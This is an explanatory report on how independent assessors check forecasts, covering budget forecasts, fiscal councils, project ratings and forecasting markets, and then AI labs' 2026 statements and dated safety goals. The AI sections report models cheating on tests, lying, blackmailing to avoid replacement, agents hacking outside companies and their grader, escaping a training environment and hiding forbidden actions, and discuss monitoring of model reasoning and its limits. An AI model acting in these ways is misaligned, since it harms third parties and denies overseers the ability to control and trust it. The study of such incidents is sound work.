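People who report on their own programme have reasons to bias the result, so an obvious remedy is to have someone else assess the programme. Governments have tried this most often with their budgets. Finance ministries forecast growth and the deficit every year and learn the results soon afterwards, so researchers have hundreds of official forecasts to check.

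### Official budget forecasts

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official budget forecasts with the actual results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments' forecasts were too optimistic, and more so for years further ahead.

| Forecast made | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
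| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Forecast errors get larger at longer range, but unbiased errors would still average about zero. In the United States and Britain, three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the countries' actual deficits. Officials there in effect kept predicting that the deficit would disappear within three years. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

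Forecasts were more optimistic in booms, when officials seem to have assumed the good years would last, and in countries bound by the euro area's rule against deficits above 3% of GDP. A government can appear to comply with such a rule by forecasting a smaller deficit. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, reports that until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above the limit predicted every year that they would get back below it.

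In the five years before they joined the euro, however, governments showed no such bias in their budget forecasts. They had to show low actual deficits to join, so an optimistic forecast gained them nothing. This suggests that pressure contributed to the bias, because the bias appeared when it became useful. Honest optimism probably contributed too, since the same governments' growth forecasts were already too high before they joined.

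### Chile's outside panels

Frankel's proposed remedy came from Chile, whose government depends heavily on income from copper. Since 2000 it has set a target for its structural balance, which is roughly what the budget balance would be with the economy at its normal level and copper at its long-run price. Two panels of outside experts estimate that level and that price, so a finance minister can't just declare a boom permanent. Chile's budgets turned out better than its one-year forecasts by an average of 1.4% of GDP.

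Frankel credits the panels, but that average covers 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for at most the last ten of those 33 years. Copper may also explain some of the caution. *Propuestas del CFA para mejorar las proyecciones de los ingresos fiscales* (2025), by Chile's independent fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, summarises the budget office's research on its revenue forecasts. The forecasts were too low from 2003 to 2011 because officials did not foresee how long copper prices would stay high, and they showed no bias from 2012 to 2018.

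Since then Chile's record has worsened. In October 2024 the budget office expected a structural deficit of 2.3% of GDP for that year, already above the government's target, and Consejo Fiscal Autónomo (2024) warned that the gap could be larger. The deficit came to 3.2% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. According to USS (2026), a Chilean university, the government has missed its target three years in a row.

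The panels could not prevent this because they judged only two of the inputs. The budget office still forecasts the revenue, partly by expert judgement, and has never published a full account of its method. It expected a new law against tax evasion to bring in 0.73% of GDP in 2026, then cut the estimate to 0.12%, according to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026). The council cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) research that estimated the yield of similar reforms at about 0.5%. A forecast based on that figure would also have been too high, but by less.

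### Do fiscal councils help?

A fiscal council is an independent public body that checks, or sometimes makes, the government's economic forecasts. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted 54 of them at the end of 2024.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found that EU budget forecasts were less optimistic where a council existed, by about 0.7% of GDP. But most councils date from after the financial crisis, so the comparison partly reflects differences between years and countries. After adjusting for this, they found only weak evidence of less optimism. The evidence of smaller errors in either direction was somewhat stronger, but the estimated improvement of about 1% of GDP was also imprecise. Growth forecasts showed no clear improvement. Banks and international agencies also forecast growth, so a finance ministry whose forecast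 differs greatly from theirs already stands out, whereas few outsiders can challenge its budget figures.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) is more encouraging. It used forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Countries set up their councils in different years, which helps to separate the effect of a council from that of a world recession. Forecast errors for growth shrank within two years of a council's creation, and errors for revenue and spending shrank after four to five years. The delay makes sense if officials become more careful only after a council has embarrassed them a few times. The delay also suggests that an assessor appointed three years before a deadline may have too little time to change a programme's forecasting.

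### Reference class forecasting

An independent assessor can use the same flawed method as everyone else, so the method matters as well as the person. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster predicts a project's result from the recorded results of similar past projects. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for public works.

Suppose a ministry plans to build a flood-warning system in 24 months. The forecaster first chooses a set of comparable projects, ideally before looking up how they went. Next comes a division, the actual duration of each project by its planned duration. Ten past systems might give these ratios:

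0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 3.0

Three of the ten finished within their planned time, so the ministry has about a 30% chance of finishing in 24 months. Half finished within 1.25 times their planned time, so it has about an even chance of finishing in 30 months. Eight finished within 1.6 times their planned time, so if the ministry wants an 80% chance, it should promise a date a little over 38 months away.

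The ministry will probably object that its project is simpler than the others, and it may be right. Kahneman and Tversky's answer was to ask how well such inside opinions had predicted results before. If the correlation was 1, the forecaster should accept the ministry's estimate, and if it was 0, ignore it. With a correlation of 0.2 and a ministry that expects to finish exactly on time, the corrected ratio is

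1.45 + 0.2 × (1.00 − 1.45) = 1.36

where 1.45 is the average of the ten ratios. That makes about 33 months.

The choice of comparison projects is the weak point. A broad group includes projects that have little in common with the new one, while a narrow group has too few to draw conclusions from. Someone who wants a particular answer can also choose a group that gives it. The problem is severe for the polio campaign, because smallpox is the only human disease that anyone has eradicated.

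### Corrections at the British Treasury

In 2003 the Treasury began telling departments to correct their estimates for optimism bias. It relied on a study of 50 large public projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald, who had found that building work took on average 17% longer and cost 47% more than planned. The guidance gives a range of corrections for each type of project. For unusual civil engineering, such as a tunnel, departments may have to add as much as 66% to the cost and 25% to the schedule.

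A department is supposed to start at the top of the range and reduce the correction as it shows it has dealt with particular risks. This rewards good preparation, but it also lets the people who want the project argue the correction down.

For transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI supplied figures in 2004 that were closer to the procedure above. A railway's promoters had to add 40% to its estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. An early use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters expected to cost £320 million, including a reserve. The correction raised this to about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. Edinburgh eventually spent £776 million on a line that combined parts of two proposed routes and opened about three years late. The plan had changed too much for a fair test, but the corrected figure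 was closer than the original.

Neither one tram line nor the official records can show whether the corrections work in general. The National Audit Office's *Delivering major projects in government* (2016) found no reliable, consistent measure of whether major projects succeeded. Some departments reported costs after inflation and others before it, and nobody systematically checked whether projects had produced their promised benefits.

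### Confidence ratings for Britain's major projects

In 2013, NISTA's predecessor, the Major Projects Authority, published the first set of the traffic-light ratings that NISTA now publishes. It considered 43% of projects likely to succeed and had significant doubts about 16%, according to the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Authority Annual Report 2012-13 and government project assurance* (2015).

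Project officials supply many of the ratings themselves. The independent ratings come from small teams of reviewers from the civil service and business, who usually spend two to four days on a project. They read its documents, interview people and write a short report. The official in charge can discuss the recommendations but can't negotiate the rating.

Ratings tend to improve over a project's life. *An empirical study of assurance in the UK government major projects portfolio* found that a typical project entered the portfolio with a middling or poor rating and went through about eight reviews before it was rated green. Some of this improvement would happen without help from reviewers, because a project has fewer unknowns near its end than at its start, and because some of the worst projects close early and drop out of the average.

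The average also doesn't show that some projects got worse. The National Audit Office followed 56 projects from 2012 to 2015. The number with good ratings rose from 16 to 25, but the number with poor ratings also rose, from 12 to 17. The number rated in between fell from 28 to 14, and more than a third of that net fall was matched by the rise in poor ratings.

None of this shows whether the ratings predicted delivery. In 2016 the National Audit Office reported that the Authority had not established a link between its reviewers' recommendations and how projects performed. Of the 42 projects that left NISTA's portfolio in the year to March 2026, 17 were last rated green, 21 amber and three red, and one was exempt from rating. Twenty-six of the 42 reported success, so at least eight of the successes were last rated amber or red, even if all 17 green projects were among them.

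A proper test would take ratings made several years before completion and check whether the projects met the dates and budgets that applied at the time of the rating. NISTA has the data to try this, since this was its system's fourteenth annual report. Instead, it has built a tool that uses past data to predict which projects' ratings will turn red. That may help it decide where to send experts, but accurate predictions of the next rating wouldn't show whether the ratings are right.

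### Forecasting tournaments and markets

Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy directly. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities on about 500 questions with deadlines, such as whether a country would leave the euro by the end of the year. The organisers scored every answer. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won by a wide margin, partly by giving more weight to people with good forecasting records.

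The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters, the top 2%, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. They tended to start from a base rate and make frequent small changes as news arrived. An institution could ask such people for the chance that it will meet a goal by its date, then score their forecasts once the date passes.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Siemens tried this in Austria in the 1990s with staff working on a software project. The market correctly predicted that they would miss the deadline while the company's planning tools still showed that they could meet it. The staff apparently knew about problems that had not reached the official schedule, much as NASA's engineers did before the Challenger accident.

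Insiders can be biased too. Economists who studied an internal prediction market at Google found that employees overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. The remedy is to let outsiders trade as well, but they know less about the project.

Both methods work best on questions that resolve soon. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. In an earlier study of political experts, Tetlock found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Forecasters answering a ten-year question also get no feedback until it is too late to learn from it.

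Markets also have a problem with distant dates, because traders could be earning interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays €1 in ten years if a goal is met, and a trader thinks the chance is 90%. If savings earn 4% a year, the contract is worth only 0.90 ÷ 1.04^10, or about 61 cents, today. Readers who took the price as a probability would think the goal far less certain than the traders do. Paying interest on the stakes would fix this, but forecasters would still have no base rate for a goal that nobody has attempted before, and one result can't show whether a 70% forecast was a good one.

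### Where independence runs out

Outsiders usually depend on the assessed body for their information. Chile's council takes the budget office's unpublished data on mining taxes and lithium prices as given. Departments supply all the project data in NISTA's report, the polio monitoring board gets many of its figures from the campaign, and outside evaluators at AI labs depend on the labs for access. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) found that deficit forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shared some of the bias in governments' own forecasts. Staff at both organizations may have picked up the bias while seeking information that only the governments had.

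Politicians can also exploit an assessor's rules. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American laws, has to assume that a tax cut will end on the date set in the law. Frankel notes that politicians have therefore given tax cuts false expiry dates while openly promising to extend them.

The body being assessed often controls the assessor's appointments or funding. In 2010, after Hungary's fiscal council criticised the government's budget, parliament removed the funding for its staff. Pressure can also be subtler. Beetsma and colleagues found that some newer fiscal councils seemed to have too little money and too few staff to do their work. But control over appointments doesn't always silence an assessor. Ministers appoint the members of Britain's Climate Change Committee, which has repeatedly contradicted them.

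Assessors may soften a verdict without being asked, because they want the programme to succeed and fear that bad news will discourage the people working on it. Some reviewers of British projects said officials became defensive about worse ratings, and some felt pressure to recommend what the official in charge wanted, such as more staff. Keeping reviews private can make people more candid, and in 2018 the head of the authority that ran the British reviews said publishing its database would "undermine the whole integrity of the assurance system". But privacy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers were right.

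Even an accurate assessment may change nothing. El Mercurio (2026) reported that Chile's government said it was surprised when tax revenue fell short in late 2025, though the fiscal council had warned it repeatedly. In Britain, the study of project reviews found that there was little penalty for ignoring a recommendation and that reviewers almost never checked afterwards. Some recommendations that officials had marked as completed came up again at the next review. Several European governments must now follow their fiscal council's advice or explain publicly why they disagree, but Beetsma and colleagues describe the results so far as mixed.

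## What do AI labs and governments say about whether safety will keep pace?

AI companies also make public statements about whether their safety work will be ready in time. Their deadline is the arrival of AI systems powerful enough to do great harm if that work is unfinished, and nobody knows when that will be. In 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs that build the most capable models, said that safety was at risk of falling behind.

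### What has to be ready

The hardest task is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers also need monitoring to notice when a system does something it shouldn't. They need security that stops thieves from copying a model and stops the model from breaking out of the computers where developers test it. They also need safeguards against misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

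Labs describe safety work as a race with capabilities because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents, programs that work largely on their own, between four and eight hours. If AI takes over more of its own development, capabilities could improve faster than past trends suggest, and safety researchers would have less time.

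The labs are also racing each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called their position a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind.

### Solvable, or falling behind?

In January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that alignment increasingly looked solvable. A year earlier, Leike had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Labs were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and some models had learned to cheat on software tests or to lie. Most were also willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

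The evidence that changed Leike's mind came mainly from automated audits. In these audits, one AI system tries to lure a model into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and another judges the response. On this measure, the model Anthropic released in September 2025 was much better aligned than its models from May, and the one from November was better still. Fairly simple changes to training had cut one kind of misbehaviour almost to zero.

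Leike called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. Models may behave better than usual when they recognise a test, but Anthropic estimated that this explained little of the improvement. The bigger limitation is that many current methods depend on researchers being able to read and understand what models do, as they still can today. Once they can't, those methods will no longer work in the same way, and Leike described that problem as unsolved.

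Leike proposes building an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, making sure it is trustworthy, and letting it work out how to align more powerful systems. A reader replied that human scientists catch errors because different groups make different mistakes, while many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Small errors of judgement could also enter at every stage of the research.

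Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, was more doubtful that AI could take over the job. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak (2026) agreed in March that more capable models had also become better aligned, but thought alignment was improving too slowly to match the rising stakes. He argued that labs could not wait for AI to solve the problem, because they would be using it for increasingly risky work in the meantime. He thought the best news was that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, so labs could use some models to monitor others, and the worst was that governments and society were not getting ready.

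The graphs are "fake" because Barak drew them from intuition. The judgement that alignment is improving too slowly may be correct, but it isn't based on numbers, so nobody can use it to work out how fast alignment needs to improve. Barak was more specific when he said researchers had to learn to monitor and align systems made up of vast numbers of agents, a problem OpenAI had within months.

### The summer of 2026

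A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

At the end of July, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Leike. They saw "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

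In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the letter's signers had asked for preparations for a possible slowdown, but had not asked anyone to slow down yet. They complained that the labs had no way to slow down together if safety work turned out to be behind schedule, but they did not say that it was.

Critics replied that the companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors, and that the signers were showing off their virtue and were naive about China. Some also asked why an industry needed the government to stop work that it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signers answered that any company or country that slows down alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

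### Pachocki and Amodei in September

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *An Alien Mind* that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

One reason was that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki thought they were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, they have to rely on watching what models do. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

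This method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Yet Pachocki also reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, was significantly better aligned than the previous one. If both statements are right, OpenAI's models were becoming better aligned while the company was losing some of its ability to check this.

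Pachocki thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. But he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had a shared set of safety standards.

Amodei changed position more openly. In a January essay, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had pursued targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that was grading them, and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

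The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei had long argued that a lab could manage the risks by investing heavily in safety and encouraging its rivals to do the same. He now thought this was not enough, because safety research would need more time as well as more money. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take the time they needed to align and protect each model, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. It did not mean a halt to training. Anthropic promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever other companies did.

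He also explained that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. In the same personal post, which was not a company assessment, he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His view is consistent with Leike's essay, since Leike also considered the alignment of superintelligence unsolved, but a reader could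 take very different messages from "looks solvable" and "not clearly on track".

### A delay and a proposed limit

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

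By delaying, Anthropic in effect admitted that safety work was not ready for this model on the original date. The delay also gave rivals time to gain on Anthropic, which matters because Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay was only six weeks, whereas Amodei had said that extra years would make a large difference.

The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will start by trying a 14-day wait.

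Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

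Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it, in a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. On this view, making superintelligence safe would take more than solving alignment, so the safety goal is harder to reach. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

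OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed-off training environment. These pauses partly support the critics of the July statement because they show that a lab can stop alone for a few weeks, though they don't show that a lab could do so for a year.

### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Some critics think the labs are doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had said Anthropic was not a safe lab. In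 *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about the problem himself.

Others think the labs overstate the danger. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades as companies and public services learn to use it. If so, society will have time to notice and correct problems, as it did with electricity. Their argument is convincing about jobs and productivity, which depend on how quickly organisations change. It is less so about OpenAI's agents, which attacked other companies without anyone having to adopt a new product. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the attack did little damage and companies can defend themselves against hackers of any kind.

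In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will advance. That fits Amodei, who changed his policy after concluding that progress had sped up. But Barak expects rapid progress and still doubts that a pause is practical, partly because governments might waste the time.

### What governments have said

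The Trump administration at first treated speed as the goal. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, and that July the White House described a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents at the labs, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

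The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its four layers could produce better evidence about safety, especially if companies publish what the auditors find. But the accord commits companies to procedures, and a company could follow all of them and still learn that its alignment work was far behind.

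Other governments have mostly commissioned evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and their safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had found a way around the safeguards of every model it had examined, although some took hours to defeat instead of minutes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February and backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply by 2030. It also warns that testing has become harder because models can increasingly tell a test from real use. The report does not conclude that safety is on track, and uncertainty about both the pace of AI progress and the reliability of the tests leaves little basis for that conclusion.

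Even a government that wanted to judge whether safety will keep pace would have trouble measuring progress. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed American framework for governing frontier AI and found no agreed way to test for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Under the framework, a federal testing centre would develop the tests later with the companies it would be evaluating.

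### Is there pressure to sound optimistic?

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." This is a journalist's interpretation, and the four layers of checks contain no duty to be optimistic, so the quote is weak evidence that the White House asked for optimism.

Asked whether he planned to talk to the Trump administration about decelerating AI, Altman replied that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but had discussed the need to pace development, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The two words mean nearly the same thing, and Altman chose the one less likely to annoy a government that wanted to win the AI race.

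Political pressure has not stopped the labs' leaders from giving bad news, however. Amodei and Brockman both signed the accord, and two months later both published warnings that AI development needed limits. Judging by the public statements alone, pressure seems to have affected the wording more than the substance. This evidence is incomplete because outsiders cannot count the warnings that people decided not to publish.

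The evidence of pressure inside a company is stronger. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff were more worried in private than the company was in public, much as NASA's engineers were before the Challenger accident.

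Labs can also gain from sounding worried. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced the delay, but this is only weak evidence that caution does not deter investors, since it is a single day's price and rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend. Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft share prospectus, but companies have a legal reason to list every risk there, since investors may sue over omissions. Hubinger's post is harder to explain by self-interest, because an employee has little to gain from saying that the employer has no plan for its most important problem.

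### Which claims can be checked?

Most of these statements don't predict a specific outcome by a specific date, so no result could prove them wrong. The table sorts the main ones by whether they could be scored for accuracy.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: in 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet | Dated forecast | Partly, by September 2027 |
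| Hubinger: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Dated forecast | In theory, by 2036 |
| Amodei: an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Conditional | Only if labs slow down that much |
| OpenAI: limits can loosen as safety methods improve | Conditional | No, as it names no first limit |
| Leike: alignment looks solvable | Hope | No, as it has no date |
| Pachocki: voluntary slowdowns will become common | Hope, partly expectation | No, as it has no date or number |

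Both dated forecasts are about when AI might become dangerous, not when safety work will be ready. They would also be hard to score. Amodei gave no probability and said only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet. If September 2027 passes without such an attack, he could reasonably say that better safeguards prevented it. A fair test would need to check whether models had the ability, for instance by having outside experts run them against a closed copy of a large network.

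Hubinger did give a probability, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether it was accurate. The forecast can be scored only if humanity survives the decade, and in that case a 10% forecast of extinction would get a Brier score of 0.01 and a 1% forecast would get 0.0001. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, although the first forecast implies ten times as much danger.

Anthropic's delay is easier to check. Outsiders can see in January whether the company starts training, extends the delay or explains what has improved. But the decision depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, so outsiders can't check whether it has met its standard unless it publishes that standard.

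A lab could make a claim about readiness that outsiders could score, such as a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 its monitoring will catch at least 95% of the acts of sabotage that outside testers plant among its agents' work. Labs have occasionally come closer to this than the 2026 statements do. In 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years, and Anthropic has set some goals with deadlines.

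## How have AI labs' dated safety goals turned out?

AI labs have set dates for some of their safety goals, and enough of those dates have passed for a first count of how many goals were met on time. OpenAI's most ambitious goal is due in July 2027, but the company disbanded the team responsible for it in May 2024.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. A new team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, planned to first build a trustworthy AI system to do alignment research, an approach Leike still proposed in 2026. OpenAI was optimistic but did not guarantee success.

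This goal was easier to check than most statements about AI safety. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing machine learning and safety researchers that it was solved, so the company couldn't declare success on its own. Leike described two milestones to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher. By mid-2026, it should have mostly finished building it, if AI models were capable enough. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the final date.

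OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the company never explained how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest at the end. Even 20% in each year would have been less than it seemed, because the amount was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of what the company had four years later.

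Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said a shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

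Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members of the team to other work. Altman and Brockman responded with a different approach to safety that put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about aligning future ones.

The July 2027 deadline is seven months away, so it is too early to count the goal as missed. But Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Unless AI dramatically speeds up alignment research, OpenAI is unlikely to convince the field by the deadline that it has solved the problem. An outside assessor who could see the team's computing budget might have judged the goal off track three years before the deadline, whereas the public learned of the computing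 shortage only when people resigned.

### Detecting problems inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations, not just what it writes. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's forecast in the same essay was less hopeful than the goal. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The goal's date therefore seems to reflect when Anthropic would need the method rather than when Amodei expected to have it.

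Scoring this goal requires knowing how many problems a model has, which nobody knows. Researchers could get around this by planting flaws themselves. Amodei described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability. If researchers planted 100 varied flaws and other teams found 90 using interpretability, Anthropic would have some evidence of reliable detection, though natural flaws might be harder to find.

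By late 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability widely and had included the results in all its recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the company's interpretability team had shifted from mainly trying to understand models fully to concentrating more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers learn less from reading it. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team had to investigate why.

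Lindsey thinks the tools for monitoring a model's internal activity urgently need to be improved and evaluated, which suggests that they are not yet reliable. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if "by 2027" means the start of 2027, and will probably miss it even if it means the end. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had warned in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that the methods were too noisy for labs to rely on them alone.

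A lab can also find a problem without fixing it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, both of which it had described in earlier system cards.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

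In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, alignment, policy and safeguards against misuse. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to report whether it meets them. It also keeps old versions of the roadmap, so outsiders can see when it changed a date or the wording. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives results for seven goals so far. The dates below are in 2026 unless another year is given.

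| Goal | Set | Original deadline | Stated confidence | Result | Change of date or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
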